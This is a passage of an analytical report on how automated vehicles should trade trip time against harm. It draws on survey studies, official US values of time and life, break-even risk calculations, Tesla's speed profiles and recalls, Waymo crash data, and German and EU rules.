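For the later choice experiment, Gros and colleagues kept the five attributes rated most relevant: physical harm, psychological harm, moral responsibility, legality and whether the victim had already lived a full life. They also added environmental harm, which participants had suggested. Time delay had also been rated but didn't rank high enough to be included. The resulting utility function therefore gives trip time a weight of zero, although no participant had to choose between saving time and avoiding harm.

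The experiment had 89 participants, mostly students, two of whom failed the attention checks. Each made 24 choices between two actions the car could take, or neither. The researchers never put a serious injury or death in the same choice as a minor injury or no harm, because they expected physical harm to decide every such case. The model likewise has a fixed rule that always selects an option from the less harmful of these two groups over one from the more harmful group, so the weights only matter when the options are in the same group. The researchers built in this priority based on a pilot with ten people, and the main experiment didn't test it. The rule also doesn't help choose the van's speed, because both speeds will almost certainly harm nobody and one is slightly more likely to kill.

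Within the harm groups, the fitted weights correctly predicted 63.8% of choices between the two actions, compared with 50% for guessing. The attributes therefore capture something about how these students decide, but a developer shouldn't copy weights like these into a car. In the model for severe harm, replacing a severe injury with a death lowers utility by 1.15, while a severe traffic violation by the car lowers it by 1.87. A car using these weights would let someone die rather than be severely injured if that avoided a severe traffic violation. Yet all participants said the car should always consider physical harm, but only 13% said it should always consider legality, and 21% said it should *never* do so. Many of the estimates were also so strongly correlated that the researchers merged or dropped several before testing the predictions.

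Gros and colleagues also conclude that moral responsibility matters more when lives are at stake, because harming someone with no responsibility has a coefficient of −1.90 in the severe scenarios and −0.72 in the others. But these coefficients come from separate models and aren't on the same scale. Divided by the coefficient for a severe traffic violation in the same model, they become 1.02 and 0.73. There may still be a shift, but it is much smaller than the difference between the raw coefficients.

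### From stated choices to a real car

A weight estimated well from a questionnaire may still not apply on the road. The deaths in Habla and colleagues' scenario are certain, and people don't reliably follow expected utility when deaths are only possible. Under expected utility, if a pedestrian's death is as bad as 1.05 passengers' deaths, then a one-in-a-million chance of it is 1.05 times as bad as the same chance of a passenger's death. Habla and colleagues report that in Meder and colleagues (2018), participants' choices in dilemmas with known probabilities varied considerably with those probabilities. Participants generally considered staying in the lane and braking hard a reasonable default, even when another action would have led to less expected harm. A ratio estimated from certain deaths is therefore a starting point for weighing small risks and needs to be tested on them.

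The way researchers present a scenario can also change the answers. In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025), 103 participants saw schematic drawings and 101 others saw 3D animations of the same situations. The drawings group's average scores nearly match those of the rating study, so these were probably largely the same people. In ordinary driving, the animations raised the relevance rating for physical harm from 3.6 to 3.8 and lowered the rating for damage to the car from 3.8 to 3.1. The animations also more often made harmless scenes look dangerous. Half of the people who saw them recognised ordinary driving scenarios as ordinary, compared with 60% of those who saw drawings.

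Part of the difference could have other causes, because the two groups took part about a year apart and were not randomly assigned. The score for arrival time stayed near 2 in both formats, even though the researchers reminded participants that "if the arrival time is never relevant, the car will never move."

The Dutch samples don't represent the public. In the choice experiment, 80% of participants were between 18 and 24, and only 8% mainly travelled by car. Most of them would meet a fast robotaxi while walking or cycling, so they have more to fear from it and less time to gain than the average adult. The Swedish sample is far better, because the panel matched the population on sex, age and education, and personal characteristics hardly affected the choices. But a little under half of the people invited don't appear in the analysis, and the results may not apply in other countries. In the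 Moral Machine experiment, Awad and colleagues (2018) found that countries differ in how strongly people favour the young and those of high status, though they share a weak preference for pedestrians over passengers. The participants were volunteers who came to a website, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

Even a perfect survey would not settle whether a developer should do what most people want. Habla and colleagues found that Swedes' preferences largely conflict with the advice of Germany's ethics commission, which rejects any distinction by age or sex in unavoidable crashes. Some participants in Gros and colleagues' study called it ethically problematic to favour the young, but the victims' ages still influenced their choices. A developer who copied those choices would build in a preference that these participants reject when they think about it.

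Averaging also produces one set of weights without resolving people's disagreements, and those weights can describe almost nobody. The average Swedish respondent would spare a single pedestrian unless the car held five people, but more than half of those shown adult pedestrians obeying the law always spared the pedestrians. In the Dutch choice experiment, agreement between respondents was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is unanimity.

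Ignoring surveys would be worse, because the developer would then set the weights without input from the people at risk. Surveys are most useful for ruling weights out. A manufacturer that counts its passengers 3.5 times as much as pedestrians can't cite any of these studies as evidence of public support. Surveys are much less useful to a regulator deciding whether to count a pedestrian as 1 passenger or as 1.4.

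The conflict with the ethics commission is also smaller for speed than for crashes. The commission accepts that a rule for minimising casualties may be defensible if it lowers everyone's risk equally before anyone knows who the victim will be. Habla and colleagues find such situations hard to imagine. Choosing a fleet's speed past parked vans comes fairly close, since slower driving lowers the risk for everyone who crosses there, though more for people who cross often.

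### Asking about minutes

None of the experiments described here makes people choose between trip time and harm, so none yields an exchange rate in minutes per injury. The Swedish studies compare lives with lives, and the Delft thesis compares safety with money. The Dutch rating studies include arrival time but no trade-off, and the choice experiment leaves arrival time out of its trade-offs. In Suryana and colleagues' interviews about the car stuck behind a cyclist, trip efficiency was among the reasons experts gave for a decision. This suggests that time matters when a scenario contains an actual delay, but 18 interviews can't measure how much.

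The risks in a choice experiment on speed would be hard to describe, though the experiment itself would be easy to set up with the logit method. Passing the van at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 1.8 seconds and adds one collision per million passes, and few people can easily judge either number. The researcher could instead describe a whole city. If 100,000 passengers each save a minute a day, they save 36.5 million minutes a year. At 80,000 minutes per injury, that time is worth 456 injuries, and at 400,000 it is worth 91. Someone who would accept an injury risk of 1 in 80,000 to save a minute on their own trip might be appalled by 456 injured neighbours, although the exchange rate is the same.

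A good experiment would ask some participants about single trips and others about the city as a whole, and give different groups different ranges of minutes and injuries. If the answers implied 50,000 minutes per injury in one version and 500,000 in another, developers could not justify programming the car with a single figure from the survey. They could still use the results to choose between 40 and 50 km/h. Those speeds tie at 30,000 minutes per collision, so if each collision counts as one injury, every rate from 50,000 to 500,000 favours 40 km/h.

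## Official values of time and life as a source of weights

For decades, transport agencies have assigned monetary values to travel time and injuries to decide whether a road, bridge or safety rule is worth its cost. Dividing the value of preventing a death by the value of saving an hour gives an exchange rate between time and lives that a developer could use in an automated car.

*Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a set of slides from the US Department of Transportation (USDOT), applies official values of time and life to an invented example. Trains at a level crossing delay 1,000 cars a day by two minutes each, and seven people have died there in ten years. At $21.80 per person-hour and 1.52 people per car, the delays cost about $403,000 a year. At $13.7 million per death, the deaths cost $9.59 million a year. A $50 million project that ends both the delays and the deaths has benefits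 of 1.4 times its cost, and 96% of the benefit comes from preventing deaths. USDOT also uses such values when it evaluates some of its rules, according to its *Economic Values Used in Analyses*.

### The price of an hour

Economists infer the value of personal travel time from choices, such as whether to take a toll road or the free road beside it. A driver who pays $3 to save ten minutes values the time at $18 an hour or more. For business trips, agencies value an hour at what the employer pays for it, including benefits.

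*Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (White, 2016) sets the American method, which divides median annual household income by 2,080 working hours and takes a fixed percentage of the result. The percentage is 50% for local personal trips and 70% for trips between cities, according to *Travel Time*, a guide to valuing time savings. In 2023 dollars, this gave $19.40 and $27.10 an hour. Business travel was worth $33.50 an hour, and the usual mix of local trips $21.10.

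Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists $21.80 an hour, in 2024 dollars, as the value of time for local personal travel. But its $28.20 for personal trips between cities implies a local value of about $20.10, so $21.80 appears to be the current value for the mix of personal and business travel.

In Britain, the Department for Transport (2025) bases its time values on a national study, and it published work on updating them in October 2025. Its appraisals raise the value of time per person by 1.5% a year after inflation, according to its *Forthcoming change*, so an hour is worth 35% more after 20 years. Unless the value of preventing a death rises as fast, a planner using these values would accept more risk each year to save a minute.

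### The price of a death

Estimates of the value of a statistical life come largely from wages. Suppose workers accept an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year for an extra $1,250. Ten thousand of these workers together receive an extra $12.5 million, and on average one of them dies from the added risk, so the value of a statistical life is $12.5 million. *Hedonic Wage Equilibrium* (2010) describes pay for fatal risk as the most successful use of this kind of wage model.

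USDOT's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) set the value of a statistical life at $9.1 million. The department has since adjusted it for prices and incomes, to $12.5 million for 2022, $13.7 million for 2024 and $14.2 million for 2025, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021).

USDOT (2024) gives injuries their own dollar values, listed by the grades police use at the scene and adjusted because an injury often turns out better or worse than it looked. The table converts these values into trip time at $21.10 an hour.

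| Harm to one person | Price (2023 dollars) | Equivalent trip time |
|---|---|---|
| Death | $13,200,000 | 37.5 million minutes (71 years) |
| Incapacitating injury | $1,254,700 | 3.6 million minutes (7 years) |
| Non-incapacitating injury | $246,900 | 702,000 minutes (16 months) |
| Possible injury | $118,000 | 336,000 minutes (8 months) |
| Injury of unknown severity | $229,800 | 653,000 minutes (15 months) |

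The ratios between these prices are still current. USDOT's *Safe Streets and Roads for All Implementation Grant Project Area Crash Data* (2026) counts one death as equal to 10.5 incapacitating injuries or 57.4 injuries of unknown severity.

The imaginary regulator's rate of 80,000 minutes per injury outside the car is less than a quarter of the official rate for even a *possible* injury. With the same ranges as before, the official price of an injury of unknown severity gives each kind of harm about 65 times the weight of time, so the weights become roughly 0.008 for trip time and 0.496 each for harm inside and outside the car.

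### The break-even risk at the hidden crossing

If an hour is worth $v$, a death costs $V$ and a manoeuvre saves $\Delta t$ hours, the highest added risk of death that the saving can justify is

$$p_{\max} = \frac{v\,\Delta t}{V}.$$

At rounded values of $18 an hour and $12.5 million per death, saving one second is worth half a cent and justifies a risk of death of at most 4 in 10 billion. Passing the parked van at 50 km/h instead of 30 km/h saves 4.8 seconds, which justifies a risk of about 2 in a billion. The official values of $21.80 an hour and $13.7 million per death give almost the same result, 2.1 in a billion.

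In the van example, the added risk of death is between 10 and 59 in a billion, depending on the injury curve. This is 5 to 28 times the limit implied by the official values, so the higher speed fails. Uncertainty about the value of life doesn't change this result. The 2013 guidance called for testing values from $5.2 million to $12.9 million, or 57% to 142% of the main figure. Applying the same percentages today gives a limit of 1.5 to 3.7 in a billion.

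Counting injuries makes the higher speed look even worse. By Monfort and Mueller's formula, about 1% of collisions at the higher speed are fatal and one in five is fatal or serious. If the serious injuries count as incapacitating and everyone else who is hit has a non-incapacitating injury, an average collision is equivalent to 1.6 million minutes, while the higher speed saves only 80,000 minutes per collision. The last column below shows how rarely pedestrians would have to step out for the two speeds to come out equal.

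| What the developer counts | Cost of a collision, in minutes | Minutes saved per collision in the example | Speeds tie if a pedestrian steps out once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| One passenger; deaths only | 375,000 | 80,000 | 4.7 million passes |
| One passenger; deaths and serious injuries | 1.05 million | 80,000 | 13 million passes |
| One passenger; all injuries | 1.6 million | 80,000 | 20 million passes |
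| 1.52 passengers; all injuries | 1.6 million | 122,000 | 13 million passes |
| The same, plus the delay to three cars behind | 1.6 million | 486,000 | 3.3 million passes |

Adding up passengers' time follows official practice, since White treats each person's time as a separate value unless there is evidence to the contrary. The odd result is that, if only deaths count and the lower injury curve is right, a car with five people is allowed to pass the van at 50 km/h but a car with one is not, though both are equally dangerous to a pedestrian stepping out.

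The last row is misleading because it counts the time lost by the three cars behind but not the collisions they avoid. *Value of Delay Time and Road User Costs* (Milligan and Pike, 2025) values the delay in Texas at $38.97 per car-hour and $53.80 per truck-hour. A truck held up for 4.8 seconds therefore loses about 7 cents, more than twice what a lone passenger gains. But without the delay, the three cars would also have passed the van at 50 km/h, each with its own chance of hitting someone. If they are as dangerous as the first car, counting the avoided collisions returns the break-even point to one in 13 million.

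The official value of time may also be too high for passengers in an automated car. White notes that when passengers can work while travelling, saving time may add little to their productivity and so be worth less. White also attributes part of the value of a saved minute to escaping tension and fatigue, which passengers may feel less than drivers do. If time in a robotaxi is worth half as much, the acceptable risk for each minute saved also halves.

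### What American states accepted

Agencies use official prices to state what they think a death is worth, but governments also accept a trade-off between travel time and deaths when they set speed limits. In 1987, the US federal government allowed states to raise the limit on rural interstates from 55 to 65 mph. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004), in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, compared these roads with places where the limit stayed the same. Speeds rose by about 2.5 mph, or 4%, and death rates by roughly 35%. In the 21 states that had raised the limit and had complete data, drivers and passengers saved about 125,000 hours per additional death.

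At the average hourly wage, the time saved per additional death under the higher speed limit was worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, with a sampling error of about a third. Ashenfelter and Greenstone treat this as an upper bound on the value of a life, because a state that valued lives more highly would have kept the old limit. Under the official values of time and life, one death is equivalent to about 628,000 hours, five times the time saved per death under the higher limit.

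In the van example, the higher speed saves 22,500 to 135,000 hours for each extra death. It fails at the official rate on either injury curve and, at best, narrowly passes at the states' rate.

The states' rate is the weaker guide for a car on a city street. Inferring it assumes that legislators foresaw the deaths, but they may have underestimated them. Rural interstates also have almost no pedestrians, so the people who saved time were mostly those who took the risk.

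### Whose risk the prices describe

The official value of life has a similar problem. A worker who takes a dangerous job chooses the risk and is paid for it, whereas the pedestrian behind the van does neither. The value therefore suits the weight on occupants' safety better than the weight on harm to people outside the vehicle, since occupants gain the time they risk their lives for. People who take dangerous jobs may also mind risk less than most people do.

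There is some evidence that a single value of life doesn't fit every risk. *Valuing Risk Reductions* (2011) used data on all fatal workplace injuries in the United States from 1992 to 1997 and rejected treating the risk of homicide like other fatal risks at work. The study didn't cover pedestrians, but its result weakens the assumption that a figure based on risks people choose also holds for risks imposed on them.

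Official values of time and life are better for ruling out a speed than for justifying it. If the expected harm to pedestrians at 50 km/h outweighs the time saved when their lives are valued at the price people accept for risks to themselves, it would also do so at any higher price. If the time saved outweighs the harm, the objection that the pedestrians never consented to the risk still stands.

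Income affects the official values of both time and life. Transportation for America (2022), a campaign group, objects that official guidance values a wealthy person's time more than a minimum-wage worker's. This objection mostly doesn't apply to car trips, because the standard American values use one national median. It is stronger when comparing modes of travel. Personal time on a high-speed train that competes with planes was valued at $51.50 an hour in 2023 dollars, compared with $19.40 for a local car trip.

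A developer who used individual incomes would create the problem that Transportation for America describes. The official prices of time and life both rise in proportion to income. For a passenger with twice the median income and a pedestrian with half of it, the exchange rate would drop from 628,000 hours per death to 157,000, so the car could take four times the risk to save the same amount of time. If both prices are based on the same national income, general income growth doesn't change the exchange rate.

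Benefit-cost analysis also adds up gains and losses without regard to who has them. USDOT's 2024 guidance acknowledges that a project with positive net benefits can leave some people worse off, and it encourages applicants to describe those people, but it recommends no method for giving their losses extra weight. It argues that national averages can partly or fully account for differences in income, but they don't account for the uneven split of risk and benefit on a street where the same residents cross in front of robotaxis every day and rarely ride in one.

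Official practice also values small time savings at the same rate per minute as large ones, and a saving of 4.8 seconds has a value only because of this. USDOT's original 1997 guidance reported a dispute over the practice, and White replies that nobody has found a convincing threshold below which saved time is worthless.

The best argument for official prices is that they treat everyone alike. A pedestrian's death is priced the same as a passenger's, and a rich passenger's minute the same as a poor one's. A manufacturer that adopted them couldn't favour its own customers. The prices are also public, and the manufacturer doesn't set them.

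A regulator could still treat the official price as a minimum and give more weight to harm outside the car. If it gave that harm three times the weight, the 4.8 seconds would justify a risk of only 0.7 in a billion.

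## Who sets the balance in vehicles on the road

A regulator that wanted cars to apply official monetary values for time and life would first need to know how much weight their software now gives to trip time and to harm. No company is known to publish these weights, so outsiders have to infer them from how the cars drive, which settings owners can change and which crashes the authorities record.

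The evidence comes from two kinds of product. In supervised driver assistance, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, the software steers and brakes, but a person behind the wheel must watch the road and is legally the driver. In a driverless service, such as Waymo's robotaxis, nobody inside is driving, and the company decides how fast the car goes.

### Speed profiles in supervised Teslas

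An owner who uses FSD chooses one of five speed profiles. The *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* chapter of Tesla's owner's manual describes them as follows.

| Profile | How the car drives |
|---|---|
| Sloth | At or below the speed limit |
| Chill | In slower lanes, with few lane changes |
| Standard | At normal speed, adjusted to the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Faster, with more frequent lane changes |
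| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry, with more frequent lane changes |

The Sloth profile is the default, but the car keeps whichever profile the driver chose last, and the driver can change it with a scroll wheel while driving. Choosing a faster profile works much like raising the weight on trip time. The manual doesn't give the minutes each profile saves or the risk it adds, so the driver has to make the trade-off without those figures.

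Until October 2025, drivers had slightly more information because the scroll wheel set an exact margin over the speed limit. Since then, the wheel has changed the speed profile, and a more assertive profile means a higher maximum speed, according to the release notes in TeslaOracle's *Tesla FSD v14 comes with the laziest speed profile named ‘Sloth’* (2025). According to the notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, the software's speed may differ from the limit, and the driver is responsible for that speed at all times.

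An earlier set of Tesla profiles shows that a single setting can shift risk onto different people. According to Tesla's descriptions, quoted by InsideEVs, the following distance shrank from Chill to Average to Assertive, and both Average and Assertive allowed *rolling stops*, in which the car passes a stop sign without quite stopping. A shorter following distance mostly endangers the people in the two cars, while a rolling stop also endangers anyone crossing on foot. Drivers could not choose a profile that combined a shorter gap on the motorway with full stops in town.

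### The rolling-stop recall

Tesla's rolling stop is a rare case of a manufacturer writing down when its cars could trade a little safety for time. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed, the car could roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) if the driver had enabled the function in the profile settings. Visibility also had to be sufficient, the software had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition was not met, the car stopped completely.

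Tesla introduced the function in October 2020. The company met with NHTSA twice in January 2022 and decided the day after the second meeting to disable the function in a recall of 53,822 vehicles. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries related to the function.

That record is little evidence of whether the trade was a good one. Suppose a rolling stop saves two seconds. At the official American values of time and life, saving two seconds justifies a risk of death of at most 8.8 in 10 billion. To show with 95% confidence that the risk was below that level, Tesla would have needed about 3.4 billion rolling stops without a death, or roughly 63,000 for each recalled car. NHTSA didn't need to settle the question, because it was in effect enforcing a trade-off already set by traffic law, which requires cars to stop at stop signs.

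### What American regulators ask about speed

NHTSA has been slower to act on speed. In October 2025, the agency said it was seeking information from Tesla about its Mad Max driver assistance mode, after drivers reported that cars could exceed posted speed limits (Shepardson, *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode*, 2025). Tesla had just reposted a description of the mode that ended, "If you are running late, this is the mode for you." NHTSA said the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for obeying traffic laws.

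Earlier that month, the agency had opened a wider investigation into 2,882,566 Teslas. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Most reports involve cars that ran red lights or moved into opposing lanes. Because the driver is responsible, NHTSA is investigating whether FSD does this so unexpectedly that an attentive driver has no time to step in.

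That question is hard to apply to speed. A driver who selects Mad Max has chosen faster driving and can see the speedometer. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent to Tesla in December, defines the suspected defect in terms of traffic signals, signs and lane markings. NHTSA asked for the miles driven with FSD engaged and the software version in each incident, but not the speed profile. Tesla could answer every question without giving NHTSA the figures it would need to compare crash rates between Sloth and Mad Max.

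The public knows even less. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe three more fatal American crashes in which a Tesla system was reportedly engaged, and question how much anyone can learn from the redacted federal records.

### Europe bargains over a speed margin

Tesla drivers in Europe can set a *speed offset*, a percentage by which the car may exceed the speed limit, but they don't have the five American profiles. The RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved FSD in April 2026 with an offset of up to 50%.

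The Swedish Transport Administration recommended in a letter of 30 April that EU member states vote against Europe-wide approval of Tesla's supervised self-driving system unless Tesla removed the system's ability to exceed speed limits, according to Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026). The agency argued that automated cars that systematically speed would undermine the law and the safety benefits of automation. Officials in Estonia and Denmark pointed out that the driver remains responsible, and both countries allowed the system.

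In October, Germany's transport minister announced an agreement with Tesla to limit the speed offset to 10%, and on 3 November the RDW approved that limit for the Dutch version (Tesla Mag, *De +50 % à +10 %*, 2026). The offset now returns to zero every time the car starts. According to Afonso's *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026), Tesla requested the changes. The system, since renamed Tesla Assisted Driving, is now legal in ten European countries. Approval across the EU needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population, and the EU has not published a date for the vote.

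The table applies the offsets to the parked van example, with the same reaction time and braking as before. Its figures are for the highest speed each offset permits. The software may choose a lower speed beside a van, and an attentive driver may brake.

| Speed limit and offset | Speed | Time saved over 100 m | Impact speed, pedestrian at 15 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h, none | 30 km/h | | no impact |
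| 30 km/h, 10% | 33 km/h | 1.1 s | no impact |
| 30 km/h, 50% | 45 km/h | 4.0 s | 21 km/h |
| 50 km/h, none | 50 km/h | | 32 km/h |
| 50 km/h, 10% | 55 km/h | 0.7 s | 41 km/h |
| 50 km/h, 50% | 75 km/h | 2.4 s | 69 km/h |

The smaller offset removes most of the danger on a 30 km/h street, but on a 50 km/h street it still saves too little time to justify the added risk. On Hussain and colleagues' curve, the extra 5 km/h raises a pedestrian's risk of death in a collision from about 6% to about 14%. If a pedestrian steps out once in a million passes, the faster car saves about 2,200 hours per additional death. Monfort and Mueller's lower curve would multiply that figure by about four. Both figures are far below the 628,000 hours that the official American values equate with a death.

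On a motorway with no pedestrians, the same 10% may be a much better trade. A fixed percentage therefore implies a different exchange rate between trip time and harm on every road, and none of the governments involved has published a calculation of those rates.

The RDW describes the offset as a margin for cases where safety and traffic flow require it. The traffic-flow argument has some merit, because a car that keeps to the limit can hold up the cars behind it. The safety argument is weaker, because SWOV found that people who drive slower than the average speed on a road don't have a higher crash risk.

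Resetting the offset to zero may matter as much as capping it, because many drivers never change a default. In the American version, if a driver chooses Mad Max, it stays selected for the next trip.

### Driverless cars and the people they hit

When a robotaxi speeds, there is no driver to blame. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless Robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) gives an estimated fleet of 1,000 vehicles and lists four incidents, none of them a crash. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to open a defect investigation. In *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, Lambert (2026) puts the deadline for that decision around 21 January 2027 and suspects that many of the 1,000 cars aren't yet in service.

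Even if the cars did speed, the videos couldn't show why. The software may have missed the sign, or it may have read the sign and matched the speed of traffic. Only the second would be evidence of how it weighs trip time against harm. European tests of the supervised system raise the same problem. In a Belgian test, the car sped and tried to pass cyclists illegally (Carscoops, *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally*, 2026). Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* (2026) reports that cars in Belgian and Danish tests had trouble reading speed limits and signs, and that one drove onto a cycle path in Copenhagen. If that car didn't recognise the cycle path, giving more weight to harm to cyclists wouldn't have helped.

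Waymo has published far more about its crashes. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), a team largely from Waymo, compared the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's vehicles had 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 82% fewer involving cyclists, 82% fewer involving motorcyclists, and 96% fewer between vehicles at junctions.

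These figures are grouped by crash type, which separates pedestrians and cyclists from everyone else but doesn't separate Waymo's passengers from people in other cars. When two vehicles collide at a junction, the injured person may be in either one. Robotaxis also drive some of their miles empty, so even a direct count of injured passengers would need adjusting before being compared with figures for human drivers.

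The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025, in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, that Waymo had since deliberately made its cars more assertive, partly because very passive cars disrupted traffic. A change like this shifts the balance between trip time and risk for the whole fleet at once, and nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

### Why a low crash rate doesn't reveal the exchange rate

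A fleet can be much safer than human drivers even if its developers put a low value on avoiding an injury. Automated cars don't drink, text or fall asleep, and their sensors can cover every direction at once, so they would crash less than people even if developers had chosen the same speeds and gaps that human drivers do.

A fleet's exchange rate between trip time and injuries depends on how many injuries it could prevent by driving more slowly. Suppose human drivers injure 10 people per million trips and two robotaxi fleets each injure 2, so both are 80% safer. If the first fleet added a minute to every trip, it would prevent 0.1 injuries per million trips, or one injury for every 10 million minutes added. If the second fleet did the same, it would prevent 1.5 injuries per million trips, or one for about every 670,000 minutes. At an exchange rate of 1 million minutes per injury, the first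 fleet is right to keep its speed and the second should slow down, although their injury rates are the same.

In principle, an analyst could estimate the rate after a software update that makes cars more assertive. They would compare trip times and injuries on the same roads before and after the update, then divide the time saved by the added injuries. But if a fleet has one injury crash per million miles, detecting a 10% increase takes about 840 million miles before the update and as many after it, since chance alone could easily produce a smaller difference. Waymo's comparison covered 56.7 million miles. Detecting an increase for pedestrians alone would take even more miles.

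The company can compare both versions of the software in simulation without waiting for crashes, and it knows how fast its cars pass parked vans. A regulator could ask for those figures without asking for the source code.

### The user's choice

In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) make the best-known case for letting the user decide. They propose a dial for unavoidable crashes, with settings that range from altruistic (favouring people outside the car) through impartial (counting everyone equally) to egoistic (favouring the passengers). Human drivers already make this choice, and the law in many countries excuses people who save themselves at a stranger's expense in an emergency. A manufacturer that programmed every car to protect its passengers couldn't claim that excuse, because it is in no danger. The dial would return the choice, and responsibility for it, to the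 person in the car.

Tesla's speed profiles give passengers a similar choice in ordinary driving, but the legal argument doesn't apply there. A passenger who selects Hurry wants to save time and is not in mortal danger, so no rule of necessity excuses endangering a pedestrian. People outside the car also have no comparable setting to choose.

Responsibility is also hard to hand back to the user. A driver can be meaningfully responsible for a setting only if they know roughly what it does, and Tesla's manual doesn't explain that. A manufacturer that wants customers to answer for their choice of profile could start by publishing each profile's injury rate.

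Letting users choose is easier to defend when they bear the consequences. How briskly the car accelerates on an empty road is mostly a matter of taste, and so is taking a scenic route, as long as it doesn't pass a school.

### One setting for everyone

In *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting*, Gogoll and Müller (2017) argue that the ethics setting should be mandatory rather than left to individual choice. They think free choice would lead to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for themselves and everyone ends up worse off. Their setting concerns crashes, but speed can create the same problem.

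Suppose two neighbours each own an automated car and sometimes walk past each other's. A fast setting saves the car's owner 4 minutes a day but exposes the other neighbour to a risk they would give up 6 minutes a day to avoid. The table shows the result for the first neighbour, in minutes a day.

| | Second neighbour's car is careful | Second neighbour's car is fast |
|---|---|---|
| First neighbour's car is careful | 0 | −6 |
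| First neighbour's car is fast | +4 | −2 |

Suppose two neighbours each choose between a fast and a careful setting for their cars. Whatever the second does, the first gains 4 minutes by choosing the fast setting. The second has the same incentive, so both choose it, and each loses 2 minutes a day compared with both choosing the careful setting. Neither can fix this alone, but a rule requiring the careful setting makes both better off, so Gogoll and Müller conclude that a mandatory setting is in everyone's own interest. The same reasoning helps explain why survey respondents approve of cars they wouldn't buy.

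The argument depends on people being alike. If the first neighbour hardly ever walks and would give up only 2 minutes to avoid the risk, two fast cars leave that neighbour 2 minutes better off than two careful ones, so the mandate is a loss for them. A child who never rides in either car only gains from the mandate. For these people, the rule transfers safety from one group to another, so it needs a moral justification as well as an appeal to self-interest. The case for protecting the child may well be stronger than Gogoll and Müller's, but the neighbour who hardly ever walks may not agree to it.

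A mandate also has to set a number for the trade-off between trip time and harm. Gogoll and Müller want the setting to minimise harm to everyone involved. That is a definite instruction in a crash, but in ordinary driving it would keep cars almost stationary, because the least harmful speed is close to zero.

### Manufacturer or regulator

Manufacturers know best how well their sensors detect a pedestrian at dusk and how far the car travels before it brakes, so they can set a lower speed where the system is weak. They can also correct a mistake across the fleet overnight. If they are liable for injuries, they have a financial reason to find the right balance between trip time and harm.

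Liability gives companies a reason to limit harm only if they bear it. With supervised systems, regulators in the United States and Europe hold the driver responsible, so a manufacturer can sell a faster driving profile and leave much of the legal risk with its customers. Tesla can make the slower Sloth profile the default and still advertise the faster Mad Max profile to people in a hurry. A robotaxi company has no driver to hold responsible, but it earns more when its cars finish trips sooner, and the people its cars endanger on the street are not its customers.

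A regulator can represent those people by setting limits on injuries and testing each manufacturer's complete software against them, as in the simulated exercise with three weights. It can also stop companies from speeding up in response to one another.

Regulators often lack the information to set this balance well. NHTSA didn't ask Tesla for crash rates by profile. European governments negotiated their way from 50% to 10%, with some holding out for zero, and a different coalition might have settled on 5% or 20%. Having regulators choose the number is still better than leaving it to the company, because officials have to defend it to voters who walk as well as drive. It would be better still if they had to publish the time saved and the injuries expected.

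### What German law and the EU require

In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving put the protection of people ahead of all other considerations of usefulness. It said the state should license automated systems only if they promise to reduce harm compared with human drivers. It also held that people who take part in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice those who don't. That principle favours the pedestrian over the passenger in a crash, but it is unclear whether driving slightly faster past a van already counts as a sacrifice.

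Its report is only advice, and the binding rules are in the German Road Traffic Act, which parliament amended in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. These vehicles' accident-avoidance systems must give human life the highest priority when harm is unavoidable and may not weigh lives by personal characteristics, but neither the report nor the Act's rules on harm determine how fast a vehicle should drive.

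The act also requires driverless vehicles to obey the ordinary traffic rules, which are more demanding. German drivers must be able to stop within the distance they can see. Around children, older people and people who need help, drivers must slow down and be ready to brake, so as to rule out any danger to those people. Taken literally, the second rule is a priority ordering, since no amount of time saved can justify a risk to a child. It applies where a driver sees such a person or has reason to expect one, so a car should slow down beside a school but perhaps not beside every parked van.

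*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), a report by a European Commission expert group, makes the nonbinding recommendation that automated vehicles put pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and vehicle occupants each at no more risk than comparable human driving does. Because the standard applies to each group separately, a manufacturer couldn't meet it by making passengers much safer and cyclists slightly less safe, then reporting the improved total. The report also recommends that vehicles compensate for the greater vulnerability of pedestrians and cyclists.

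EU Regulation 2022/1426 has governed the approval of fully automated vehicles since 2022. Under it, the system must not protect the lives of people outside the vehicle less than the lives of those inside, and it must not weigh people by personal characteristics. A manufacturer that counted its passengers 3.5 times as much as pedestrians would have trouble defending that under the first rule. However, the regulation doesn't stop a manufacturer from counting both groups equally and giving both a low weight against trip time.

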